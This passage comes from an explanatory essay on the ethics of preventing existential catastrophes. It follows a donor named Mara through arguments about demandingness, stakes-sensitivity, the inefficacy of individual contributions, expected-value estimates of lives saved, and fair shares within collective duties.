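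The remaining revision is about whom a moral theory burdens. Some philosophers reply to the demandingness objection that a more lenient morality burdens other people. If Mara may keep her money, a child who could have slept under a mosquito net bears a much heavier burden than Mara would have borne by giving. Mogensen had found this reply persuasive but thinks it fails for the far future. Anything that changes the long run also changes which people are born, so most people who live in a worse future could not have had better lives if Mara had done more, because they would never have existed. People who are never born bear no burden either. Meanwhile, a utilitarian who devotes everything to the future leaves today's poor without help. Mogensen thinks this makes utilitarianism less plausible, though he accepts that others will judge it differently. The original reply is still a good one for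 a catastrophe in Mara's own lifetime, since most of the people it would kill are already alive.

### When the stakes are very high

Someone who is not a utilitarian might still think that people's freedom to please themselves shrinks as the stakes rise. Greaves and MacAskill base an argument on this idea:

1. When the stakes are very high, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way, and a person's prerogatives are comparatively minor, she ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
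2. All of this is true of the most important decisions that people face today.
3. So in those decisions people ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

The first premise is the *stakes-sensitivity principle*, which Greaves and MacAskill consider very similar to the weak version of Singer's premise. They support it with the example of wartime, when people plausibly lose their usual freedom to enjoy luxuries, live with their families or even avoid serious danger. They think the second premise is clearest for someone choosing a career, or deciding where to give money she has already set aside for good causes. They are less sure how much a person must set aside. But they say that even if there is a limit to what morality can require, the vast majority of people in rich countries are nowhere near it.

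How much the principle demands depends on what "comparatively minor" means. If it means minor compared with the stakes, almost any sacrifice is minor when 10<sup>16</sup> lives are at risk, and the principle is nearly as demanding as utilitarianism. If it means minor by ordinary standards, Mara should redirect her donations but probably doesn't have to give up work she loves. The wartime comparison supports the more demanding reading, but wars usually end within a few years, and governments share out the sacrifices through conscription and rationing. An existential risk could last for centuries, and Mara's colleagues are not being made to share the sacrifice.

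Charlotte Unruh rejects the principle altogether in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). In her view, the duty to do good is limited from the start, rather than an unlimited duty from which people's own interests partly excuse them. People should help others often enough, but they have some freedom to choose how. The duty therefore doesn't grow with the stakes. Preventing extinction is one of many ways to fulfil it, and Mara could volunteer at a hospice instead.

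Richard Chappell answers Unruh in *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity*. He imagines a person whose finger is resting on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning stranger. It would hardly be decent for her to lift her finger without pressing because her own cause is music. He then adds a second button that would benefit the arts, and supposes that only the first button she presses will work. Some people may now think it permissible for her to choose the arts and let the stranger drown. But if the lifesaving button would instead prevent a genocide, Chappell thinks it would clearly be indecent to choose the arts.

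This is a strong argument against ignoring scale when helping requires no sacrifice. Pressing either button requires none, so the argument doesn't show how much anyone must give up. For Mara it supports a fairly modest conclusion. If she is going to give away a tenth of her salary anyway, and believes it would do vastly more good against pandemics than anywhere else, she should not simply give it to whichever charity she likes best.

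Chappell also argues that philosophers pay too much attention to duty. He says good people want to act well and don't stop at the minimum they can get away with. Even if nobody has a duty to do more good, doing more is clearly better, other things being equal. That is hard to deny, but it shows only that Mara could do better, and her friend was trying to show that she is doing something wrong.

A separate objection is that reasons to act may not add up in the way that benefits do. Mara's $10,000 would reduce each living person's chance of dying by one in ten billion. No single person could complain much if she kept it, and some philosophers don't think that billions of tiny complaints amount to a serious one. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a Briton who fought in the Second World War, or a person who votes, also makes only a tiny difference to any particular person, but that in at least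 some such cases people clearly have a duty to act. Karri Heikkinen, in a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, argues that they have not shown the opposing views to be mistaken. Greaves and MacAskill concede that nobody in their examples passes up a chance to save many identified people, as a donor who turns from present needs to the far future may do.

Mogensen also objects, according to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of his *Staking Our Future*, that even an extraordinary life does not make the person who lives it better off, because that person would otherwise not have existed. Creating a better future with different people in it might therefore be the best thing to do without being obligatory. Greaves and MacAskill answer that governments plainly ought to fight climate change, although nearly all the expected damage would fall on people not yet born and any policy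 would change who those people are. Neither of Mogensen's points about unborn people makes it less bad for the living to die in a catastrophe.

### Duties to the future and the past

People who distrust this arithmetic may still think they owe it to someone to prevent extinction, most obviously to the people alive now. Anyone who recklessly endangers those people violates their rights. But Mara isn't doing that, so her duty to protect them is again a duty to help. Some philosophers have looked for duties to other generations.

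Giacomo Floris (2026) argues in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future* that people in the distant future already have rights against those living now. In his example, the present generation can spend resources either on limiting the effects climate change will have in two thousand years or on trivial benefits for itself. If it chooses the trivial benefits, it wrongs those distant people, even if a later generation solves the problem in time. Floris calls them "expected persons", meaning that they are sufficiently likely to exist. He points out that people can respect the wishes of the dead, so a person need not exist now to have a claim on the living.

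Floris doesn't think these claims are equal to those of living people. He argues that expected persons matter only because actual persons do, so actual persons have a higher status for now. If the same resources could feed people who are hungry today, and the interests on both sides were equally weighty, the hungry should come first. On this view, protecting the distant future would be a key moral priority but would not outrank everything else.

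Floris's argument works better for a ruined climate than for extinction. Someone born into terrible conditions has an obvious complaint. If humanity dies out, the people who were expected to exist never do, and it is unclear which of their rights anyone has violated. Floris could reply that the wrong takes place when people act, whatever happens later. Even so, a right to decent living conditions is much easier to defend than a right to be born.

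In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that even if humanity unanimously decided to cause its own extinction, this would wrong earlier generations, who sacrificed their lives and livelihoods for posterity, because it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. In separate work, Riedener concludes that Christians who follow the ethics of Thomas Aquinas should also take human-caused extinction very seriously.

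These arguments imply that it is wrong to bring about extinction or carelessly let it happen. They are much vaguer about what someone like Mara must give up to prevent it. If she voted to abolish her country's pandemic defences to save $20 a year in tax, Kaczmarek and Beard could say that she was squandering what earlier generations had left her. They would find it much harder to show that she must retrain as a virologist.

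## Whether one person's contribution makes a difference

Mara might accept that people must help when they can, but doubt that she can help. Thousands of specialists already work on pandemics and nuclear weapons, governments make the most important decisions, and one software engineer probably won't affect whether a catastrophe happens. If that is right, she would be giving up her evenings or her career without making a difference.

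Philosophers have mostly discussed this excuse in connection with climate change. In *It's Not My Fault*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) imagined someone driving a gas-guzzling SUV just for fun. Many such drives together warm the planet and harm people, but this drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm, and nobody could trace a flood or a heatwave to it. Sinnott-Armstrong considered the moral principles that might forbid the drive and found none that did. In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) defended the same view against its critics, though only for "reasonable amounts" of greenhouse gas.

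One critic, Avram Hiller, asked what does cause climate change if individual acts like a Sunday drive don't. He started from John Nolt's estimate that the average American's lifetime emissions seriously harm one or two people, and calculated that a Sunday drive is morally equivalent to ruining somebody's afternoon. But that figure is an average over many drives, and Sinnott-Armstrong could reply that a particular drive may still do no harm.

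"It would have happened anyway" is a poor excuse for people who do harm directly. If a man shoots someone who was about to drink poisoned tea, he has still killed that person, even though the poison would have. Mara isn't causing the catastrophe, though. Her main reason to act is that she might help prevent it, and if she can't, she no longer has that reason.

### A small chance of a large effect

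The usual reply is that an act with a tiny chance of affecting the outcome can still matter if the outcome is very large. Derek Parfit's *Correspondence* (1981), a letter to a philosophy journal, gives the example of a nuclear engineer. It may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but most people don't think it would be irrational for the engineer to worry about the same chance of killing a million, because the large number roughly cancels out the small one.

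Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, used this idea to explain how shoppers affect farms. In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens only after he has sold 25. So 24 out of 25 customers make no difference, and the other one causes the farm to raise and kill 25 birds. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order. In expectation, she causes one chicken to be raised and killed, the same as if the butcher ordered them one at a time. This is true for any crate size, because a bigger crate makes her less likely to trigger an order but increases the number of chickens ordered in the same proportion.

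Mara can reason in the same way. Suppose that a million careers in prevention would together lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Perhaps nearly all of these people would change nothing, while one of them noticed the fault that would have let a virus out of a laboratory. If Mara has no idea whether she would be that person, her career lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million. With eight billion people alive, it saves

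8,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 80 lives

in expectation. At about $5,000 a life, she could do as much for people alive today by giving $10,000 a year to malaria charities for 40 years. She would almost certainly never see any result from her career, but 80 lives is a great deal for one person to achieve.

### When the chance is far below the average

The figure of 1 in 100 million is also an average. Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that one person's chance of tipping the outcome is often so small that the expected effect of acting is far below the average. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts in his basement at the start of each month. Richard has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000 of them, and he sells the rest to a neighbour as stove fuel. He would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. A customer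 who buys one shirt therefore has almost no expected effect on how many he prints, because there is practically no chance that sales will come to exactly 18,001. Kagan's reasoning would put the expected effect at about one extra shirt.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar buffers at every stage, such as the meat that supermarkets fail to sell in time. Even a small buffer, if reliable, can make one purchase extremely unlikely to affect production, just as one vote is extremely unlikely to decide a big election when one candidate has a dependable lead.

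Chappell answers in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) that arguments of this kind count equally against collective effort. If Richard, the shirt printer, will print no more shirts until he gains more than 2,000 extra customers, then 500 extra customers together have no more effect than one. Chappell concludes that such cases involve no real mismatch between what each person should do and what they should all do. This may reassure consequentialists, but Mara's friend needs to show that her effort isn't pointless, and his reply doesn't do that.

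Budolfson's objection is strongest when people know roughly where the threshold is and that they are nowhere near it. If a petition needs 100,000 signatures and already has two million, Mara's signature won't affect whether it succeeds. She can seldom know this about preventing a global catastrophe, where there are no signatures or sales to count. The problem may be so easy that the people already working on it will solve it, or so hard that ten times as many would fail, but she can't be sure of either. Some preventive work also helps without reaching a threshold. For example, a laboratory that repairs its ventilation removes one possible source of an outbreak, whatever other laboratories do.

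Mara should still treat the 80 lives as a guess about an average, which may be much too high for her, for instance if her employer could easily hire someone just as good. If her own chance is a hundredth of the average, her career saves an expected 0.8 of a life, the same as a single $4,000 gift to malaria charities.

### Helping without making a difference

Kagan's reply assumes that an act can help only if it might make a difference. Julia Nefsky (2023) rejects this assumption in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*. She uses Parfit's case of ten thousand men suffering from thirst in the desert. Ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that someone will drive to the men. Each pint gives each man only an extra drop, too little for him to notice, but if nobody gives a pint, the men go on suffering.

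Nefsky holds that pouring in a pint can help even though it makes no difference. It helps if, when someone pours it in, the men might go on suffering partly because too few people give water. It would not help if a machine were set to fill the rest of the cart however much people gave. Nefsky calls cases like the original *open*, because the outcome still depends on what people do, and those like the machine case *closed*.

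Not every contribution helps in an open case. Suppose two starving hikers reach a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. Two passers-by put in a $5 bill and a $10 bill, which is enough for three bars. A quarter from a third passer-by would buy no more food, and Nefsky thinks that person has no reason to add it just to have taken part. A wish to show solidarity also can't explain why people should give their water, since they could show it just as well by holding up a banner.

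Mara seems to be in an open case, judging by her own estimate. She puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 20 even with others working to prevent it, so she doesn't think their work has settled the matter. If a disaster might happen partly because too few people check laboratory software, then by Nefsky's standard she would help by checking some. Sharing alarming articles with friends who have already read them would be more like adding the quarter.

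But Nefsky's account leaves open how strong this reason is. Mara could have a reason to spend an hour checking software and a reason to spend 30 years on it. Before giving up her job, she would need some idea of how much good each would do, which means estimating probabilities again. James Fanciullo makes a more basic objection in *What is the point of helping?* (2020). He argues that even if people sometimes have a reason to act when they seem unable to make a difference, it can't be the one Nefsky identifies.

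### How other dangers reduce the benefit

The figure of 80 lives counts only people alive now, and including later generations makes it far larger. If ten billion people live in each of the next 10,000 centuries, the future holds 10<sup>14</sup> lives, and reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million seems to save a million of them in expectation. David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that estimates like this are too high, often by many orders of magnitude.

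One mistake is to confuse the risk over humanity's whole future with the risk in a single century. If the risk in each century is *r*, the chance of surviving *N* centuries is (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives for cutting the risk by one in 100 million assumes that survivors would have ten million centuries ahead of them. But for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk must stay below about 2 in a million per century. Many people who worry about extinction put it at 15% to 20% for this century alone. On those estimates, the seemingly tiny reduction would require making every century roughly 100,000 times safer, and nobody alive today can do much about the risk in the year 50,000.

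Another mistake is to ignore *background risk*, the chance that something else will kill everyone later. Suppose that Mara reduces the risk only in this century, and that the risk in each later century is constant. By Thorstad's reasoning, the expected number of lives she saves is then

reduction in risk × lives per century ÷ risk per century.

With ten billion lives per century and a reduction of 1 in 100 million, the results are as follows.

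| Risk of extinction in each later century | Lives saved in expectation |
| --- | --- |
| None for 10,000 centuries | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 |
| 20% | 500 |

The case for spending on catastrophic risk can depend heavily on assumptions about future risk. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by a hundredth. On their most favourable figures, which include a 2% risk of such a catastrophe each century, each year of life saved would cost 12.5 cents. Thorstad calculates that the cost rises to $50 if the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, and to $250 if the spending makes only the present century safer. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

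*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that believing extinction is likely tends to weaken the case for working to prevent it, although people who believe this usually take it as a reason to do that work. If later centuries are as dangerous as this one, people who survive the present danger probably won't survive for long.

The remaining mistake is about population. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and most demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking by about 2100. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe wipes out humanity first. If 30 billion are born, Mara's career would save about 300 future lives.

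Thorstad's critics reply that the danger may be temporary. A commenter on his blog series, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, supposed that humanity faces a 10% risk in each of the next ten centuries, after which the risk per century falls to one in a million. Even with a population of only one billion, reducing this century's risk by 1 in 100 million would then save nearly four million lives in expectation. The commenter gave this scenario at least a 5% chance of being right, which still leaves about 190,000 expected lives saved. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) applies similar reasoning to population size. If there is a 1% chance that people will one day fill space with happy minds, the largest population estimates shrink only a hundredfold.

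The arithmetic is right, but it makes the case depend on a small chance of an enormous future. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog objected that accepting the case also requires believing that some dangerous technology, used well, could remove nearly all the other risks. Someone who finds that plausible has a strong reason to work on prevention, while someone who doesn't may reasonably think the benefit to future people is modest.

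Thorstad's critique affects the original 80 lives much less. Those people are already alive, so Mara only has to consider what else might kill them in their lifetimes. *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* gives an example in which AI has a 90% chance of ending the world, pandemics 10% and asteroids 1%. If these dangers are independent, reducing the risk from pandemics by 1 in 100 million would save about 8 lives instead of 80, because AI would probably kill the same people anyway. The same reduction in the risk from AI would save about 71. But if the total risk is no more than Mara's 1 in 20, other dangers lower the figure of 80 by at most four.

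### The chance of making things worse

So far Mara has assumed that her work would reduce the risk. It might increase it. A researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models to make them safer may publish something that companies use to make them more powerful. Suppose there is a 55% chance that Mara's career lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million, and a 45% chance that it raises it by the same amount. The expected number of lives saved is then

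(0.55 × 80) − (0.45 × 80) = 8.

That is what she could achieve by giving $1,000 a year to malaria charities for 40 years. Even this assumes that her mistakes would be no bigger than her successes. If a mistake would raise the risk by 1 in 80 million, she would cause one death in expectation.

In 2026 a former employee of an effective altruist organisation explained on LessWrong why this kind of uncertainty had led them to stay out. The writer had quit in November 2022, the month that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, hurting about a million people. Its founder had been one of the movement's main donors. Around the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic, both founded by people who had worried about dangerous AI, were starting to race each other. The writer feared that years of support for AI safety had mostly made AI advance faster. For a long time the writer felt guilty about leaving, but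 eventually concluded that it was wrong to aim for a big impact without being certain that it would be good.

A reader who liked the essay replied that certainty is a very high bar. This reader agreed that the world would be better off if a number of people in AI safety stopped working on AI, but thought the others should learn to avoid deceiving themselves rather than wait until they were certain. The reader seems right about certainty, since a man who pulls a child out of a pond can't be certain that the child won't grow up to be a murderer. *The Cluelessness Objection*, a chapter in an online guide to utilitarianism, gives the standard answer, which is to judge acts by their expected value because nobody can know all their consequences.

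But Mara can't estimate the expected value well either. If the chance of doing harm is 50% instead of 45%, then in expectation her career saves nobody, and at 55% it leads to eight more deaths. Hardly anyone can predict the effects of AI research that accurately, and people usually overrate their own projects. The danger of doing harm is greater when many people act alone on mistaken judgements.

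The odds must be better still if causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. If Mara has a 45% chance of doing harm, she should decline the job if she counts a death she causes as even a quarter worse than one she fails to prevent. If the chance is 25%, she should decline only if she counts it as more than three times as bad. So the possibility of doing harm can justify refusing a job when the odds are nearly even, but it is a much weaker reason when the odds are good.

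It also doesn't justify doing nothing about the risk. Suppose Mara could instead maintain software that warns hospitals of new outbreaks. She thinks this would have a 95% chance of reducing the risk by 1 in 400 million and a 5% chance of increasing it by the same amount. In expectation, that job would save 18 lives, more than twice as many as the more ambitious one. The LessWrong writer gave good reasons for leaving a particular line of work, but they wouldn't justify refusing to work on outbreak warnings.

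### Whether a tiny chance can create a duty

A chance of 1 in 100 million may be enough to create a duty, though Mara might say it is too small. It is about the chance of dying on a five-mile drive, and most people think a driver should make sure the children in the back are wearing seat belts even on a short trip. If the million people in the earlier example all ignored their small chances, they would together give up a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of extinction, which is worth 80 million lives in expectation.

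Frank Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, sets two conditions for a duty to contribute. The person must have a good enough prospect of helping to bring about the outcome, and must be able to raise its probability "to an appropriate extent". These conditions could be read as ruling out very small probabilities. Parfit's example of the engineer suggests that what counts as appropriate should depend on the stakes, and it should presumably also depend on how much the person would have to give up.

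Suppose that by writing a ten-minute letter Mara would lower the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. In expectation that saves 0.008 of a life, about as much as giving $40 to malaria charities. The letter takes so little time that the tiny probability doesn't excuse her if she never does anything of the kind. Changing careers is a much larger sacrifice. Saving eighty lives would be a strong reason to change jobs, but if she already gives $10,000 a year to malaria charities, she is doing as much good for people alive today without changing. As with her donations, the case for prevention in particular then depends either on future generations, and therefore on Thorstad's dispute with his critics, or on a much larger cut in the risk.

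Mara can't justify doing nothing by saying that the outcome doesn't depend on her, because she doesn't know that. She can fairly refuse a particular job if she has good evidence that it would achieve almost nothing or is nearly as likely to do harm as good. But she would have to look into the job to get that evidence, and she hasn't looked into any yet.

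## Duties held by a group and the individual's share

So far, what Mara might achieve on her own has been compared with what she would give up. But nobody could prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war alone, so she might say that the duty to prevent one belongs to humanity as a whole. She would then need to know what humanity's duty requires of her. If everyone who could help did so, her part would probably be small. But most of them do nothing, and it is much harder to say whether she must therefore do more.

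### Whether an unorganised group can have a duty

Some jobs are too big for one person. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, points out that a well-organised society usually has agencies for them, such as a fire department. Humanity has no agency with the power to prevent global catastrophes, so in this respect it is more like a crowd of strangers.

In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held argued that even a "random collection" of strangers can be morally responsible for doing nothing. In her example, the passengers in a subway carriage watch one of them beat and strangle another, although together they could overpower the attacker. Held thought they were responsible for not intervening because it was obvious what they should do and that it would help. When it is not obvious what to do, the strangers could instead be responsible for failing to organise themselves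 into a group that could decide.

CounterPunch's *Collective Responsibility and Our Moral Compass* (2021) applies Held's argument to train passengers who, by its account, did nothing while a man attacked a woman. She obviously needed help, the man had no visible weapon, anyone could have called the police, and no other passenger would have objected. But people usually disagree about how likely a global catastrophe is and what would prevent it, and many would object to measures that others favour. Held's point about organising is therefore more relevant to Mara than Held's verdict on the passengers.

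Stephanie Collins argues in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) that only groups with enough structure to act as agents can have duties, so a crowd can't have them. Individuals have duties only to do what they are able to do, so Mara can't have a duty to prevent a catastrophe by herself. But individuals may still have failed in a duty if the catastrophe happens, because Collins argues that they can have *collectivisation duties*, which are duties to take steps towards forming a group that can act. Once the group exists, it has the duty and can divide up the work. The main example in her book *Group Duties* is a person drowning off a beach. If the people on the beach are organised, a poor swimmer's job might be to call the emergency services.

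Anne Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *The limits of joint duties*, agrees that a random group is not an agent, because it has no established way of making decisions and no identity apart from its members. But she thinks that members who are able to act together can hold a duty jointly. If a rider falls on a trail ride, for example, the other riders in her view share a single duty to help. Collins replies that there is no single duty, only a duty for each rider to act in light of what the others are doing. In *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, Gunnar Björnsson disputes Collins's defence of the claim that groups need a decision procedure to have duties.

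This dispute matters less to Mara than it might seem. If Schwenkenbecher is right, Mara must do her part where she and others can act together. She and six colleagues might be able to check a laboratory's software together, but she can hardly act together with eight billion strangers. Collins, in *Beyond Individualism*, says that people should signal their willingness to coordinate with others, and that citizens of rich states have a duty to help their state fulfil its own duties. Mara could tell a charity that she will volunteer if five other engineers do, and she could write to her representative about pandemic defences. All these philosophers imply that she should do something, but so far they haven't said how much.

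### Murphy's limit

Liam Murphy (2000) argues that the duty to help others is collective. He thinks utilitarianism goes wrong mainly by being unfair to those who do their part, because it asks more of them whenever other people fail to do theirs. "Surely I should only have to do my own fair share," he writes. Noggle quotes this passage and disagrees with it.

Murphy turns this complaint into a *compliance condition*. Schroeder (2013), in *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence*, quotes a version that Murphy also gives, which is looser than his full statement. When some people fail to comply with the duty, it may not demand more of anyone else than it would if everybody complied from now on and the rest of her situation were the same. So under this condition, others' failure to do their part does not increase what Mara must sacrifice.

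Suppose preventing some catastrophe takes 1,000 person-years of work, and 1,000 people are able to help. If they all shared the work equally, each would give one year, but only 100 are willing to help.

| | Years from each helper | Total person-years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 help | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 help, within Murphy's limit | 1 | 100 |
| 100 help and take up all the slack | 10 | 1,000 |

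On Murphy's view, each of the 100 owes one year of work, which leaves nine-tenths of the total undone. If they had to take up all the slack, each would owe ten years.

The words "from now on" are important. Suppose the 100 have each worked for a year, so that 900 person-years remain. If Murphy started the calculation again, full compliance would require 0.9 years from each of the 1,000. The same 100 people do that, 810 person-years remain, and the next share is 0.81 years. If he went on starting again, each willing person would eventually owe

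1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 years,

which is full slack-taking by instalments. To limit anything, he has to fix the shares at one moment and not recalculate them. Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, argue that any such moment would be arbitrary. If people arrive at a pond one by one, when should they divide up the drowning children? They add that if one bystander saves all the children without effort, the others no longer have to save any. What people owe therefore does depend on what others have done, at least when it makes the duty lighter.

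### Two rescuers and two children

A simpler case is more awkward for Murphy. Megan and Nick are walking past a shallow pond in which two children are drowning, and each of them could easily save one. Megan saves one, but Nick keeps walking. If Nick had done his part, Megan would have had to save only one child, so under the compliance condition she may leave the second to drown.

According to Schroeder, Murphy and L. Jonathan Cohen, who held a similar view, both accept this result, though seemingly with reluctance. Kugelberg and Stemplowska report that Murphy may exempt some special emergencies, but not recurring ones. Even so, most people would say that Megan must go back in. Few would doubt it if a falling tree had blocked Nick's path, and the child needs her just as much when the obstacle is Nick's selfishness.

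In *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008), Richard Chappell accepts that it may be unfair for people to have to do more because others do less. But someone will suffer for Nick's failure whatever Megan does. Either she goes back and gets wet a second time, or a child dies. Chappell thinks anyone who cares about fairness should be far more troubled by the child's death.

In *Fairness and Fair Shares*, Keith Horton (2011) tries to keep what is right in Murphy's complaint. Murphy had said that requiring people to take up the slack is not unfair in the usual sense, because the requirement is the same for everyone. Horton answers with the example of a prison warden who promises extra rations for a month of extra work, then demands a second month before he will hand them over. The warden treats the prisoners unfairly even if he does this to all of them. Horton concludes that asking Megan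 to do more than her share is unfair too, but that unfairness can be slight or serious. A second trip into shallow water is a very small burden, so a child's life easily outweighs the unfairness. Nine extra years of work is a much greater one. Horton thinks the objection may be decisive when the burden is great enough, even if others would benefit greatly, but he doesn't say how great.

Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, blames the unfairness on the people who shirk, and thinks philosophers are wrong to blame the principle that makes others cover for them. If Megan goes back, Nick has wronged both the child he ignored and Megan, who had to do his work. Finley's real-life example is the naval rescue programme that Italy began after a migrant boat sank off Lampedusa in 2013 and more than 300 people died. Italy found the programme expensive and asked the rest of the European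 Union for help. Critics complained that the operation that replaced it focused mainly on guarding borders. On Finley's account, a country in Italy's position has a fair complaint against its neighbours but still has a duty to rescue people.

Cohen worried that a duty to take up the slack would encourage shirking, since anyone tempted to hold back could count on more conscientious people to step in. Finley replies that the shirker still does wrong, but grants that this may not remove the temptation. This incentive to shirk is a real drawback of taking up the slack, especially when the same task recurs every year, but in the pond case it is a poor reason to let a child drown.

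### Miller's defence of fair shares

David Miller (2013) defends a more moderate limit in *Justice for Earthlings*. He considers cases in which everyone's fair share is clear and covering for others would be a significant but not excessive burden. He argues that justice requires people to do their share and no more. If Bert steals Anne's money, it would be good of Charles to get it back for her, but Charles commits no injustice if he doesn't, because Anne's loss is Bert's responsibility. Miller also thinks that someone who accepts in advance that she must cover for everybody else is not treating them as responsible adults. She is like a mother who asks her small children to help clear the table, and is pleased if they do, but knows that the job is really hers.

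Kugelberg and Stemplowska object that people don't usually think a wrongdoer's responsibility excuses everyone else from helping the victim. Miller would agree with them about Megan. He thinks she has a *humanitarian* duty to save the second child, and deserves blame if she refuses. The main difference from a duty of justice is that nobody may force her to fulfil it. A passer-by who can't swim may threaten to push Nick's car into the water unless he helps, but may not threaten Megan once she has done her share. If the second child drowns, Nick is mainly responsible and owes any compensation due.

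Miller's distinction therefore has little effect on Mara's own duty, but it may affect what her government can require of her. The government is permitted to tax her to pay for its fair share of watching for new diseases. It is harder to say whether the government is also permitted to make her pay for what other governments neglect, and Miller offers no formula for deciding.

### Why a group's duty can leave its members latitude

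Schroeder agrees with Murphy that the duty to help others can belong to a group, but thinks Murphy divides it too neatly among its members. In one of his examples, a piano trio agrees to paint David's house in return for rehearsing there. Alice falls ill, and David comes home to find the house two-thirds painted. Bob and Carol tell him they have each done their third, so his complaint is against Alice. David could fairly answer that the trio can settle that among themselves, but they all owe him a painted house.

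Schroeder uses this idea to explain how a duty can be imperfect. A duty has to require something definite. If there is no amount that Mara must give, it is hard to see how she has a duty to give at all, and if there is one, she seems to have no latitude about giving it. Schroeder answers that the definite duty belongs to the group. For example, a society might have a duty to feed everyone in a famine, while each member's part is indefinite because the society has not decided how to do this.

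Nobody can work out a group's decision just by adding up its members' opinions. Suppose three directors agree that their company will fail unless it cuts costs. One wants to lay off workers, another to reduce benefits and the third to defer pay. Each proposal loses by two votes to one, though all three want some cut. The company has no plan until the directors have debated the options and chosen one. A group also needs a back-up plan for when some members don't do their part, and Schroeder thinks societies usually lack one.

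Megan and Nick had no back-up plan, but after Nick left only one was possible, so Megan must save the second child. In a famine there are many reasonable back-up plans. The government could tax people who have given nothing or offer incentives to give, or people who have already given could give more. Some of these plans would cost Megan little, so she doesn't have to give away most of her income. But she owes at least what every reasonable plan would require. If the reasonable plans for preventing a catastrophe would cost Mara $300, $800 or $2,000 a year, she owes at least $300. Schroeder suspects that most people in rich countries owe far more than they give to relieve poverty.

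Mara is party to a moral failure if her society does not fulfil its duty, even if she pays her $300. Schroeder thinks members of a group with no adequate plan should help it get one by voting, lobbying or protesting. This resembles Collins's duty to organise, although Schroeder and Collins make opposite assumptions about whether the unorganised group already has a duty.

Schroeder doesn't claim to have shown that groups have a duty of beneficence. If other people's need is enough to create such a duty, then individuals have it too, and it may be as heavy as Singer thought. A group's duty would add to that burden. His proposal works better where a group has caused a problem or agreed to deal with it, so it suits nuclear weapons, which governments built, better than asteroids.

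### When part of the effort may achieve nothing

A poverty programme that gets half the work it needs can still help about half the people, but a half-built spacecraft can't push an asteroid off course. Suppose an asteroid is heading for the Earth, and building a spacecraft that could deflect it would take 1,000 person-years. If 100 people give a year each, as Murphy asks, they will have done only a tenth of the work when the asteroid arrives.

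A reader of Chappell's post described a smaller case. Bob needs two doses of a medicine. One dose would only make him sick, while two would make him just as sick but protect him from a much more serious disease. Two people were each supposed to supply a dose, and one of them doesn't. The other should then give Bob two doses or none, not just his fair share. The reply in *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* was that Murphy fixes the size of a person's sacrifice but not what she does with it. The 100 could therefore stop work on the spacecraft and spend their year on something more useful, such as storing food for any survivors, though this wouldn't stop the asteroid.

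Taking up the slack could also fail. If 99 of the 100 gave ten years each and the last gave only one, they would fall nine person-years short, and the 99 would have given up a decade for nothing. Each of them therefore needs some assurance about the others before starting, whereas a donor in a famine can feed somebody whatever the other donors do. This makes the willingness to coordinate that Collins asks people to signal especially important here.

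Recruiting more people may be better than having each of the 100 take up the slack by giving nine extra years. Nine recruits giving a year each would do the same amount of work, and recruiting them is the lighter burden if persuading each person takes less than a year. If it takes a month, somebody who gives only the single year that Murphy asks for could recruit twelve people, adding twelve years of work instead of one. Miller notes that as long as the people who have held back can still change their minds, those who have done their share may press them to help instead of doing their work for them.

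Unlike with the asteroid, nobody knows how much work it would take to prevent most real dangers. Suppose the amount needed is equally likely to be any whole number of person-years from 1 to 1,000. Each year of work then adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of success, so 100 people giving a year each have a 10% chance of preventing the catastrophe. In expectation, a tenth of the work does a tenth of the good, as in the poverty programme, although there is a 90% chance that it prevents nothing. Mara therefore can't conclude that her year would be wasted just because most other people aren't helping.

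Other tasks are more like a human chain, another of Miller's examples, which reaches the people in the water only if every link is in place. If all countries but one eliminate a virus, it can spread again from that country. The others can't make up for this by working harder at home, but they can send vaccines and doctors there if the country lets them in.

Catastrophes also make it hard to say what Murphy's limit requires. Another reader of Chappell's post asked how much ordinary Germans should have risked to prevent the Holocaust. If everyone had done their part, Hitler would have given up his plan and nobody else would have had to risk anything, so Murphy's view seems to imply that ordinary Germans owed nothing. Likewise, if everyone behaved well, nobody would release an engineered virus on purpose, and Mara's share of preventing such an attack would be close to zero.

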